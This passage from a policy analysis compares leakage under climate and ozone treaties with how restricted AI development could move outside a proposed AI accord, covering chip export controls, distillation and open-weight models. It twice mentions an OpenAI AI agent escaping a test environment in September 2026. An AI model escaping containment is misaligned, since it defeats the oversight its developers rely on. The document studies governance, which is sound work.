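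Models predict more leakage than researchers have found in practice. Branger and Quirion (2014) compared 25 modelling studies of climate policy adopted by a group of countries. Most estimated that leakage would offset 5–25% of the group's emissions cut, with an average of 14%. The average fell to 6% with a border adjustment. But Naegele and Zaklan (2019) examined trade in manufactured goods under the EU's carbon market and found no evidence that the market had caused leakage.

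Both results can be right. The models are generally based on a substantial carbon price that firms pay in full, but in the years Naegele and Zaklan studied, allowances were often cheap and factories received most of them free. Their trade data would also not show leakage through lower world fuel prices, which the EU's border charge does little to prevent. The measured result is therefore weak evidence of what will happen as the free allowances disappear.

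India and China have criticised the EU's carbon border charge as protectionist. Russia requested consultations at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in May 2025, the first step in a formal dispute. The United States obtained a promise of more flexibility in a joint statement that August. Britain plans a similar charge from 2027. In 2025 China extended its carbon market to steel, cement and aluminium, which should reduce what its exporters owe at the EU border. However, China had been planning that expansion for years, so the border charge may have affected only the timing.

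### Are trade measures legal?

A ban on trade with non-parties appears to break two WTO rules. Members must treat similar goods from every member alike, and they may tax imports and exports but generally may not prohibit them. The general exceptions allow a government to break these rules if its measure is necessary to protect life or health, or if it helps conserve an exhaustible natural resource and the government also restricts its own producers or consumers. Even then, the measure must not discriminate arbitrarily between countries in the same situation or be disguised protectionism.

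The Montreal bans probably meet these tests. The OECD notes that the ozone layer is an exhaustible resource and that most governments had agreed on the need to act. The exemption for non-parties that met the treaty's limits also helps. The word "necessary" posed the greatest risk, because earlier trade panels had rejected measures when a less restrictive alternative was reasonably available.

Nobody had brought a case against the bans by 1997. According to the OECD, governments were reluctant to challenge a treaty so many of them had signed, and few countries were still outside it. There seems to have been no case since, and little opportunity for one, because every country had ratified the original treaty by 2009 and its first four amendments by 2014, according to the WTO's *Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol on protecting the ozone layer*. The ban on HFC trade cannot start before 2033.

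The closest precedent is a 1998 ruling by the WTO's appeals body against an American ban on shrimp from countries that did not protect sea turtles from fishing nets. The appeals body accepted conservation as a valid purpose, but objected that the United States had negotiated seriously with some countries and not others. In 2001 it accepted a more flexible version of the ban. A trade measure based on how foreign producers make their goods can therefore be legal if the government applies it fairly.

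Legal doubt can discourage a trade measure even when no one has brought a case against it. In 2002 the commission for southern bluefin tuna considered banning imports from Belize, Cambodia, Equatorial Guinea and Honduras. *Catching On?* lists consistency with WTO rules among the commission's reasons for not doing so, though the commission's records also suggested that these countries had stopped exporting the fish to members.

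A government that loses a WTO case can face retaliatory tariffs. After the WTO ruled against American steel tariffs, the EU prepared tariffs on products such as Florida citrus, and President Bush withdrew the steel tariffs in December 2003 before the EU imposed its own. But the WTO's appeals body stopped hearing new cases in December 2019, so a losing government can now block a ruling by filing an appeal that cannot be decided.

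### When trade measures work

The Montreal result was not unique, but the conditions behind it are uncommon. Trade measures had the most effect when members controlled a market that outsiders could not easily replace. The best comparison is between the bluefin and toothfish fisheries, which both used catch certificates. Only the bluefin members included a buyer as dominant as Japan.

Members also have to be able to identify the restricted goods. A customs officer can test a cylinder for CFCs or check the catch documents for a shipment of tuna, but cannot tell from imported steel how much carbon its production emitted. This helps explain why the Montreal parties gave up on banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, and why the EU relies on reported emissions and default values.

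Checking is easier when there are few producers. A few chemical companies made most CFCs, and owners based largely in Taiwan controlled most of the tuna boats under flags of convenience. Carbon dioxide comes from far too many factories for the EU to inspect each one.

How much a country would lose by giving in matters at least as much. Honduras could strike boats off a register and lose almost nothing, and most countries could replace CFCs more cheaply than they had expected. Countries that wanted chemical weapons for their security had much more to lose, and restrictions on a few industrial chemicals did not persuade them to join.

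## How restricted AI work could move outside an accord

One AI developer outside an accord could undermine it more than one chemical maker could have undermined the Montreal Protocol. A CFC plant makes a limited number of tonnes a year, but a trained AI model is a file that anyone who holds it can copy for almost nothing. Developers and governments have so far only proposed limits on how capable models may become, so nobody has observed leakage from such a limit. The evidence comes from what customers, researchers and rival developers do without one.

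### Accords among companies

The most specific proposal comes from OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed that leading AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, but a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

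They suggested perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as the shared measure. Companies first pretrain a model to predict large amounts of text, then use reinforcement learning to train it on tasks such as writing code and solving science problems. Perplexity measures only the result of pretraining. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responded for Anthropic, a rival American developer, by publishing its scores and offering to work on shared measures. But Kaplan also warned that companies could easily game a limit on perplexity, and that the limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning. Members could then keep their promise while their models became more capable. This would be a gap in the rule, like the early nuclear guidelines' omission of inverters, and it would matter even if no work moved outside the accord.

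Companies already want an accord partly because they fear outsiders. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after one of its AI agents escaped from a test environment, and Altman and Brockman wrote that this came "at a real competitive cost". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives and researchers who think they cannot safely slow down alone. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes a letter in which 1,224 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop the tools for a coordinated slowdown, but did not ask for the slowdown itself.

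Companies have already signed two weaker accords, and some large developers stayed out of each. One is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six American technology companies signed in September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary promise of internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord has no penalties and no timetable, according to Stan (2026) in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. The signatories included Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House lunch where the companies agreed on the text, but neither company signed.

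A different group of companies signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. It included Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the French developer Mistral. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. None of the leading Chinese developers was among the first signatories. Meta's chief executive drafted the American accord after the company had rejected the European one, while Microsoft and Amazon did the opposite.

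A company that doesn't sign the EU code is still subject to the EU's AI Act if it offers such models in the EU. Signing is a voluntary way to show compliance. The White House accord is not backed by a comparable law, although Open Magazine reported that the administration was considering one.

### Accords among states

An accord among states would bind every developer on a party's territory, including those that refused to sign a company accord, so the developers outside it would be in other countries. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, puts the two kinds of accord in separate steps of a three-step plan. Amodei first wants each leading company to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law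 stands in the way. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. The second step deliberately leaves out Chinese developers, so its members would need a lead large enough to slow down without losing it.

In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Andy Burnham announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, to seek an agreement among states called the "Manchester Compact". Burnham set out four aims: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers disclose risks and incidents, independent experts check how developers manage those risks, and people who would misuse AI cannot get it. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that the government will seek this agreement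 before introducing its own AI law.

None of the four aims sets a maximum capability, which affects what could leak. Under a cap, outsiders could sell more capable products that customers may want and members are not allowed to offer. Rules on testing and disclosure let members sell the same products as outsiders, but at a higher cost or a later date.

China is the most important country likely to stay outside an American-led accord. In October 2026 President Trump rejected calls to work with it on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). But the two governments have some contact, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, welcomed White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting incidents.

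### Why market share understates the loss

In the chemical examples, outsiders with a small share of the market could replace only a small part of the members' production cut unless they built new plants. An AI developer with 2% of the world's customers could release a model above the members' cap and offer it to everyone the next day. The developer would still need many chips to serve them all, which might limit it for a time.

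Even that limit largely disappears if the developer releases an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters others can download and run themselves. Customers can then run the model on their own or rented computers, including computers in member countries, so the outsider needs no computing capacity to serve them. Joining the accord later would not undo the release. Closing a CFC plant ends its output, but a government that orders a developer to stop publishing models cannot recall the copies people already have.

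Suppose a cap holds members' models at a score of 100 when they would otherwise have reached 120, and an outside developer reaches 120 and wins 5% of customers. The accord still looks strong if judged by use, because 95% of customers use models that respect the cap, but it no longer limits the best model available, which scores as high as it would have without the cap.

Which measure matters depends on the harm. If the harm grows with the number of users, as it might when people rely on a chatbot's bad medical advice, a small share outside the accord does limited damage. If one group with one model could cause a disaster, such as a large cyberattack, the share hardly matters. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, part of a research institute that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), argues that a single reckless project outside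 the agreement could undo the caution of every party. This risk is closer to the nuclear trade than to CFCs, because a buyer of nuclear technology needed only one willing supplier.

### Customers switch to an outside model

A cap on CFC production can create a shortage at once, but a cap on AI capability would not by itself give customers a reason to leave until a developer outside the accord exceeds it, because the members' models would still be the best available. Customers who need the extra capability can then switch quickly, sometimes by changing a few lines of code, though those who use a model to tidy up emails may never switch.

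Chinese open-weight models are the most likely alternative. On OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many companies' models through one account, these models processed about 13% of all text in the year to November 2025 and nearly 30% in some weeks, by OpenRouter's own count. This suggests that many users will accept a Chinese model. But the figures are a poor estimate of these models' share of the whole market, because OpenRouter's users have chosen a service that makes switching easy, and the count excludes models that companies run privately.

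Chinese models are close enough in quality to American ones to make the threat credible. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of about seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. *America First*, a newsletter essay written after the Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model, also puts the lag at only months. Anthropic describes Chinese developers as "not far behind" in model intelligence, despite a large American and allied lead in computing power. These comparisons cover models that people can test. American companies also have stronger unreleased models, so a cap that included those could begin with a wider gap.

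Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that American companies and policymakers fear that slowing down alone would give China the lead. This fear could weaken an accord before any customer has switched to a producer outside it, just as the fear of leakage helped keep the United States out of the Kyoto Protocol.

### Training or researchers move

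A developer can train a model outside the country where it has its offices. Anthropic claims, according to The Decoder, that Chinese developers stay close to the lead partly by using American computing power in data centres abroad. These developers went abroad to find chips, but a company could rent computers there in the same way to avoid a safety rule.

Whether a developer could avoid a restriction by moving abroad depends on the type of accord. A company that has promised to respect a cap breaks its promise if it exceeds the cap anywhere. But a state's law may apply only within its own territory, as the Montreal limits did, and a developer could then do the restricted training through a foreign subsidiary. The MIRI team also worries that member states could secretly move research to non-member countries. It proposes that parties forbid their citizens and companies to fund, host, teach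 or otherwise assist banned research anywhere.

Restricted AI work may have few places to go outside an accord. An analysis cited by Anthropic predicted that Huawei, the leading Chinese chipmaker, would supply only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. A large training project would therefore probably need chips from companies in the United States and allied countries, which gives those governments some control over where the project can move.

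Researchers can move with much less equipment. The MIRI team argues that few people can advance the most capable models, so a handful of them could make a large difference to an outside project. They might only have to change employers within the same city to leave a company accord, but they would have to emigrate to leave an accord among states. The language, the politics or the risk of prosecution at home would deter many of them.

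No record exists of how researchers respond to a cap, and the available evidence is mixed. The 1,224 people who signed the letter evidently don't regard coordinated restraint as a reason to leave. Amodei reports that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates and that many came because of its responsible practices. If so, some researchers would move towards the members of an accord. But Amodei has an interest in saying this, and people who accepted a job at Anthropic are a biased sample. The researchers most likely to leave for an outside developer are the few who most want to build what the accord forbids. The MIRI team proposes paying for former AI developers to move into safer research, which would make them more expensive for outsiders to hire.

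### Outsiders build on members' work

AI developers outside an accord can use members' research to catch up. They can read published methods, download open-weight models, or train their own models on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation.

Anthropic alleges that Chinese developers have used thousands of fake accounts to collect answers from American models. It competes with these developers and wants the US government to restrict them further, so its claim needs independent support. *America First* agrees that Kimi K3 drew in some way on American models, but admits that its evidence is mainly "a few interesting tweets". It also notes that Chinese researchers invented several techniques that American companies now use. Cutting off the exchange of ideas would therefore hurt the accord's members too.

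Members of an accord would have to show one another and the public that they are respecting a limit, and some of what they disclose would also help outsiders. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that publishing the company's perplexity scores gave competitors a clearer picture of its position (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Scores alone probably help rivals very little, since they show how good a model is but not how to build it.

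Detailed inspections are harder to publish safely. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the non-profit evaluator METR, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR was able to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could speed up other developers. An accord could give inspectors full access and keep the details secret, but outsiders deciding whether to join would then have to trust the inspectors that members were complying.

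### How long a cap would last

A simple model shows how these inputs affect the time an accord could gain. Suppose members stop at a cap while the best outside developer is *g* months behind, measured at its own normal pace. If nothing else changes, it reaches the cap in *g* months. Now suppose that a fraction *f* of its pace depends on the members' methods, outputs and open-weight models, and that the members cut off all of these on the day they stop. The outsider continues at 1 − *f* of its former pace, so it needs

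*g* / (1 − *f*)

months. With a gap of 6 months and half its pace dependent on members, it takes 12 months instead of 6.

| Gap at the start | *f* = 0 | *f* = 0.25 | *f* = 0.5 | *f* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| 6 months | 6 | 8 | 12 | 24 |
| 12 months | 12 | 16 | 24 | 48 |

Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to make their models safer. In this model, an accord facing an outsider 6 months behind would gain a year only if half of the outsider's pace depended on members and they could cut off that half entirely.

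Members probably could not remove all of the help, because outsiders already have the published papers, the downloaded models and the answers they have collected, and can keep learning from them. If members could remove only half of it, *f* would fall to 0.25 and the delay to 8 months. A member that carelessly published the weights of a model at the cap would do more damage, because every outsider with enough chips would reach the cap immediately.

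The outsider would have made the same progress without the accord, so the gap itself is not leakage. But the accord could also speed the outsider up. Investors might put more money into a developer that expected to have the most capable model to itself, and some researchers might join it. If this added a fifth to the outsider's original pace, the 12 months in the example would become about 8.6, because it would be moving faster than the accord's members by 0.7 of that original pace rather than 0.5.

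The weakest part of the model is its assumption of a steady pace. Amodei believes AI has been advancing much faster since the summer of 2026 because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. If an outsider six months behind doubled its pace halfway to the cap, it would reach the cap in four and a half months. A shortage of chips would slow it down, particularly if each improvement needed more computing power than the last.

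The table describes only an outsider close to the lead, which today means a developer in China or an American company that refused to sign. The MIRI team's plan includes the United States, China and the countries that make advanced chips as founding members. The remaining non-parties would have few chips and be years behind, and the team expects they would need many more years of research to make up for the shortage of computing power. So it probably matters more whether China joins than whether dozens of smaller countries do.

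### Why less might move

*America First* argues that the United States might be able to slow AI progress everywhere without a treaty. If Chinese developers advance mainly by copying public American models, they will slow down when progress on those models slows. The essay calls this speculation and proposes measuring how much each foreign model depends on American ones. The MIRI team disagrees, and expects that if the leading country halted, the second-placed country would catch up and then carry on as before.

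The catch-up model can separate these two claims. An outsider can copy members' existing work until it reaches the cap, so it may get there in 6 months even if it depends on them heavily. After that it has nobody ahead to copy, and if half its pace came from the leaders, it advances at half speed. Progress that would normally take another 6 months takes 12, so it reaches the next level of capability 18 months after the members stopped. Without a cap, the members would have reached that level in 6 months. The accord would have delayed it by a year, even though an outsider overtook its members.

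The outsider would stop at the cap only if its dependence were almost total. That seems unlikely for Chinese developers, given the techniques they have invented and how close they have come with less computing power. Their dependence may also shrink. In testimony to the US Senate, Chhabra (2025) warned that China's leaders know where the country is behind and are mobilising vast national resources to catch up. American companies would also have to accept losing their lead for a time. *America First* partly avoids this by assuming they could keep advancing privately while slowing what they release. That would protect the lead but do little about risks inside the companies, such as an AI agent escaping during a test.

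Another reason to expect little movement is that safety rules may cost little. OpenAI already spends an extra 20% of computing power on safety monitoring, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. If computing made up half of a company's costs, monitoring on that scale would raise its total costs by 10%. Many customers would pay that much more for a better model, and some businesses might prefer a supplier that outsiders had inspected. Modest cost differences did move a good deal of lending in British banking, where one bank's loan is much like another's. A 10% difference would matter as much in AI only if models became equally interchangeable.

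This argument works well for rules like those in the White House accord or the Manchester Compact, which would mostly require companies to test, report and accept inspections. A cap could cost far more, because a developer that held back its best model for a year would lose a year of that model's sales, and an outsider might use the time to win its customers. Altman and Brockman's limits could still cost little if members met the safeguards quickly and moved on to the next limit, but then outsiders would have had little time to catch up anyway.

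## Trade measures open to an AI accord

Members of an AI accord could deny outsiders four things: advanced chips, rented computing power, use of members' AI models, and access to their markets. Chips give members the most influence for now, because a large training project needs thousands of them and very few companies can make them. The United States already restricts access to chips and rented computing power to keep its lead over China, so there is some evidence of how such measures work. But the American rules do not offer China access in return for limits on its AI, so there is no evidence on whether such measures would bring a country into an accord.

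### Advanced chips

A chip ban denies outside developers the hardware to train large models and to serve many customers. Governments would enforce it through export licences, as they do the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines. Chips should be easier to control than nuclear goods because a refused buyer has fewer other sellers to approach. Belfield (2024) notes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that each dual-use item on the nuclear suppliers' list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three.

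The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China but allows some others. Licence conditions in the Federal Register (2026) cap a company's shipments of a product to China and Macau at 50% of its shipments to American customers. Even modest imports matter, because the forecast that Anthropic cites puts Huawei's 2026 output at only 4% of Nvidia's, measured in computing power. Chinese imports of 4% of Nvidia's output, legal or not, would therefore match everything Huawei makes.

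US licensing rules for chip exports depend on the buyer's nationality as well as its location. In May 2026 the US government confirmed that exporters need a licence to sell advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in any country, according to CM Trade Law (2026). A Chinese AI developer therefore cannot legally avoid the chip rules by using a subsidiary abroad, as a chemical company could to avoid the Montreal Protocol's limits.

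Smuggling is harder to stop. Chips are small and expensive, and a shipment can pass through several countries before it reaches its user. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) describes American and Singaporean investigations into a company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. A new American rule, in force since 19 November 2026, requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of diversion. Because smuggling is hidden, nobody knows how many chips get through, just as nobody knew the quantity of CFCs smuggled.

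Belfield proposes giving each advanced chip a unique identity in a registry and using random audits to track it from owner to owner. Certificates for bluefin tuna work in much the same way, but inspectors can check a fish only before it is eaten. Auditors could check a chip repeatedly because it stays in use for years.

A ban also gives the outsider a reason to build its own industry. South Korea quickly began to make more of the CFCs it used, perhaps because its buyers expected parties to stop selling to them. A chip industry takes longer to build, partly because China cannot buy the most advanced chipmaking machines (Chan, 2026, *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*). Chinese companies can also design chips and have them made abroad. The November rule makes this harder by narrowing the ways a foreign factory can show that a chip from an unapproved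 designer falls outside the controls. Chinese firms evidently still want to use foreign factories, since China's commerce ministry promised near-automatic export licences to companies that send their designs abroad for manufacture (CCTV News, 2026, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问*).

### Remote use of data centres

Developers can train models on rented chips. Chinese companies have rented Nvidia chips in Malaysia and elsewhere without importing them. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department agency in charge of export controls, issued the November rule to stop companies from using foreign data centres to get round the chip restrictions (BIS 2026).

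An interim American export rule requires a licence for chips that the exporter knows will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo, or to their subsidiaries (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). "Significant" means more than 12 million points of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. Nvidia's H100, a widely used chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s.

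Training DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model of early 2025, took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Running at 40% of their peak speed, 760 H100s could do that in about five months. They would need more than ten years for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the level at which several governments have proposed extra scrutiny. The hardware threshold therefore blocks the largest projects but allows smaller ones. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, but a company could rent just under the limit at several unconnected sites. Splitting the chips this way would make it awkward to train a single large model, but would be much less of a problem for serving customers.

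The rule applies even if a data centre takes on Chinese customers after its chips arrive, and American chips remain subject to export controls when they are built into a foreign-made server. Data centres that already provide this much computing power to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. They must also identify their end users, ABC News reports. This resembles a home regulator applying its capital rule to a whole banking group. Enforcing it will probably take a similar number of staff, since a developer could hide behind a company with no obvious Chinese owner.

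So far there are only forecasts of the rule's effect. Moonshot usually has a major release every six months and expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Its rival Z.AI had hoped to release its next flagship model by the end of 2026, but the rule could delay the release until 2027.

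If each Moonshot release still brought the same improvement, the company would advance at half its former pace. In the previous section's catch-up model, an outsider six months behind the cap would then need twelve months to reach it instead of six. But the forecast assumes a complete loss of access, and companies adapt. On 23 November Z.AI released a smaller model, built on one with 750 billion parameters, and said a new design let it match models three or four times that size.

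Much of the rule's cost falls on countries that did not write it. The Business Times reported that Asian data centres were approaching American customers to replace Chinese ones, and that the hourly rental price of an Nvidia B300 chip fell by 7% in less than a month, from $7.72 to $7.19. Other factors may also have lowered the price. If the rule was the cause, American developers gain cheaper computing power while Malaysia loses business, which makes the measure easy for the United States to maintain and harder for Malaysia to support.

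### Access to models

Members could also refuse to let outsiders use their models, mainly to stop outside developers from training on the models' answers. Foreign customers would lose access too. AI companies would have to do most of the enforcement, by checking who opens accounts and watching for large-scale copying. The Montreal Protocol included a similar duty to discourage exports of CFC technology, and New Zealand reported that it had found no effective way to carry it out.

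Companies may be getting better at blocking distillation. A single anonymous source told The Business Times that increasingly effective safeguards had helped to delay Z.AI's new model, which the company had planned to release in November. This account fits the wider point in Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) that distillation could undercut the chip controls, because a developer can gain capabilities from an American model instead of using its own computing power to develop them. An accord that withheld only chips would push outsiders towards distillation, so members would need to block both.

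Governments could also control exports of model weights. The United States issued a rule in January 2025 that covered some weights, announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, and formally removed the control on weights in November 2026.

China is cautiously moving the other way. In October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the overseas deployment of models containing restricted technology, but not access through a programming interface, where the model stays on the company's computers. Models with at least 2 trillion parameters could face restrictions, and Chan names Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max as models above that size. Yuyuan Tantian's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, a commentary from an outlet linked to Chinese state media, also mentions thresholds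 of more than 10²⁶ training operations and capabilities among the world's top ten.

The draft would do little to restrict the open-weight models that most threaten an accord. Open-source releases would get near-automatic licences, and technology that is already public would need none. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance. Yuyuan Tantian says that DeepSeek and MiniMax have registered and then released models openly and licensed them abroad. The outlet has an interest in reassuring foreign customers, but its account is consistent with the ministry's published exemptions. An accord's members might welcome the draft's proposed ban on exporting technology that uses AI to generate and alter malicious code.

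China also offers easier exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body it proposed in 2025. An American-led accord could therefore have to compete with China's offer of access, and a country might use each offer to get better terms from the other side, as India did with reactor suppliers in the 1950s. But controls can also hurt the exporter. Chinese companies reportedly warned regulators that tighter rules could limit the adoption of their technology abroad, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*.

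### Selling AI services in member countries

Members could require every developer that sells AI services in their markets to meet the accord's standards. A developer outside the accord that refused would lose its revenue from customers there. Regulators could enforce the rule with licences and fines. Host countries set similar conditions for foreign banks, as the EU's AI Act does for foreign developers.

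Such a rule puts little pressure on a developer that gives its models away, because it has little foreign revenue to lose. Regulators would have to target the users instead. Regulators can easily identify a chatbot sold under its developer's name. If a local company downloads an outsider's open-weight model, adjusts it and sells it under a new name, they can demand the company's records because it is on their territory. But they might never learn of a firm that runs the model only for its own staff.

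Products made with AI are even harder to restrict. If an engineering firm in an outside country designs a pump with a model above the members' cap, nothing in the finished pump shows which model the firm used. Similarly, a clean circuit board did not show whether it had been washed in CFCs, and in 1993 the Montreal parties decided not to ban such goods. Software and translations raise the same problem and do not pass through customs. Members could ask exporters for declarations, but nobody could check most of them. China's draft avoids the problem by exempting products made with the listed technologies.

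*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes certifying countries instead. A new international organisation would check whether a country's AI regulation met agreed standards. Members would refuse imports from uncertified countries if AI played a part in the supply chain, and could refuse to sell those countries chips. Customs officers would need to know where a product came from but not which model its maker had used.

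Members that banned trade with outsiders in products involving AI would have to decide which products those are. If nearly every firm uses AI, the ban would cover nearly all trade, which few governments would accept. A ban limited to AI services would be more credible, though companies in member countries could use an outsider's model over the internet and sell the results as their own. Members that applied a ban evenly might also be able to defend it under trade law, as the United States did with its revised shrimp ban.

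### What three proposals offer outsiders

The MIRI team proposes the most demanding agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². The United States and China would lead the coalition. Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement is much less demanding. A country would have to regulate its most advanced AI developers, for example by making them report large training runs and assess the risks, and an international agency would certify that the country had done so.

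| | What a country accepts | What it gains by joining | What it risks by staying out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | A ban on large training runs, and monitoring of any site with computing power above that of 16 H100s | Security, and AI infrastructure for permitted uses | Loss of chips and chipmaking supplies, sanctions, visa bans, disruption of banned projects |
| Belfield | Certified regulation of advanced AI | Advanced chips | Loss of advanced chips |
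| Trager and colleagues | Certified regulation of AI | Trade with members in products that involve AI | Loss of that trade, and possibly of chips |

Some countries would give up much more than others by joining the MIRI team's agreement. DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much computing power to train as the agreement would allow, so a country with a developer of that standard would have to stop work it had been doing since early 2025. A country without one would give up, at most, the ambition to have one. It might welcome AI infrastructure in return, although its researchers would also face limits on what they could study.

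Belfield's offer resembles the nuclear suppliers' full-scope rule of 1992, which put pressure on countries that wanted to import reactors. A chip agreement would likewise have the most influence over countries that want advanced chips but cannot make them. Belfield acknowledges that such an agreement would matter much less if better algorithms, or ways of spreading training across many sites, reduced the need for large concentrations of chips.

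Trager and colleagues suggest that certification could require a country to apply the import and export bans. Each new member would then increase the trade that outsiders lose, as in Barrett's model of the Montreal Protocol. Belfield's agreement would have this effect only if the new member made chips or something needed to make them.

### When an outsider would gain by joining

Suppose joining the accord and accepting its cap would cost an outside country $40 billion a year in lost AI business. Its developers earn $20 billion a year from customers in member countries, and chips from members are worth another $30 billion a year to its economy. If members close only their markets, staying out costs the country $20 billion a year, less than joining would, so it stays out. If they also withhold chips, staying out costs $50 billion a year, so it joins.

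Now suppose that after five years its own chipmakers can replace half of what the members used to supply. Staying out then costs only $35 billion, so the country would gain by leaving the accord unless members offered it something worth at least $5 billion a year. The figures are invented, but a chip ban probably does put less pressure on outsiders as they learn to make chips. The Montreal ban had less of this problem because anyone who built a CFC plant in 1990 was investing in a shrinking market, whereas demand for AI chips is growing.

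Trade measures also hurt the members that impose them, and a large outsider can increase the harm. On 29 September 2025 the United States extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of companies on its control lists. Ten days later China announced broad controls on batteries and rare earths (metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics). A Chinese spokesman presented the controls partly as a response, according to Mayer Brown's *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025). After about six weeks the United States suspended its rule for a year, and in exchange China agreed to suspend its new controls, the law firm Squire Patton Boggs reports.

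None of the countries that lost their tuna exports could have answered in this way. In 2025 the American restrictions failed Barrett's test of a credible threat, because the United States evidently decided that keeping them would do it more harm than lifting them. The record since then is mixed. President Trump suggested that the commerce secretary might have delayed restrictions on one suspected diverter of chips to avoid a "blow up" with China. Yet the administration announced the remote-access rule on the day Trump left for a trip that was due to include a meeting with China's leader. An accord's members might accept more harm to themselves than either episode suggests, if they feared a disaster more than a trade dispute.

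Inducements would be harder to design than the payments under the Montreal Protocol. The equipment that the Multilateral Fund paid for was of no use for making CFCs, but chips that a country receives for medical research could also train a banned model. This is one reason Scher and colleagues want inspectors to have continuous access to large groups of chips. Rented computing power would be safer to offer than chips, because members could cut it off. Access to members' models would attract few countries if they could download a model nearly as good from an outsider.

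An accord's strength also depends on which country stays out. If that country made advanced chips, or the machines for producing them, and kept selling to everyone, it could undermine the accord, just as a single willing seller could undermine the nuclear suppliers' export rules. American law reduces this risk by covering some chips made abroad with American technology. The risk remains, which is why some senators want to compel the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on exports to Chinese chipmakers.

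If China stayed out, a chip ban could slow it for as long as its own chip industry remained behind, but China might retaliate further. If the United States stayed out, the other members would have to persuade most of the leading developers to join, and could withhold little from them except customers. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American halt alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If both countries halted but made no effort to enforce the halt worldwide, they might gain a couple of years before someone else caught up.

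They expect the United States and China together to attract nearly all the other countries. That is plausible in the tipping model, since an outsider would then have hardly anywhere to buy chips or the best AI models. Similarly, after China and India joined the Montreal Protocol, the market left outside it was too small to be worth much. The hardest step would still be getting the United States and China to agree, because there is no larger country to push either of them.

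### Why companies cannot do this alone

Companies that sign an accord cannot stop goods at the border or refuse export licences, so they could only put pressure on an outsider through their own buying and selling. Suppose five AI developers promised not to rent from any data centre that served a sixth, because the sixth had rejected their cap. The data centre's operator might well drop the sixth to keep the other five. But the five would be competitors agreeing to cut off a rival's supplies, and courts and regulators treat such boycotts with great suspicion under competition law, even when the companies give safety as the reason.

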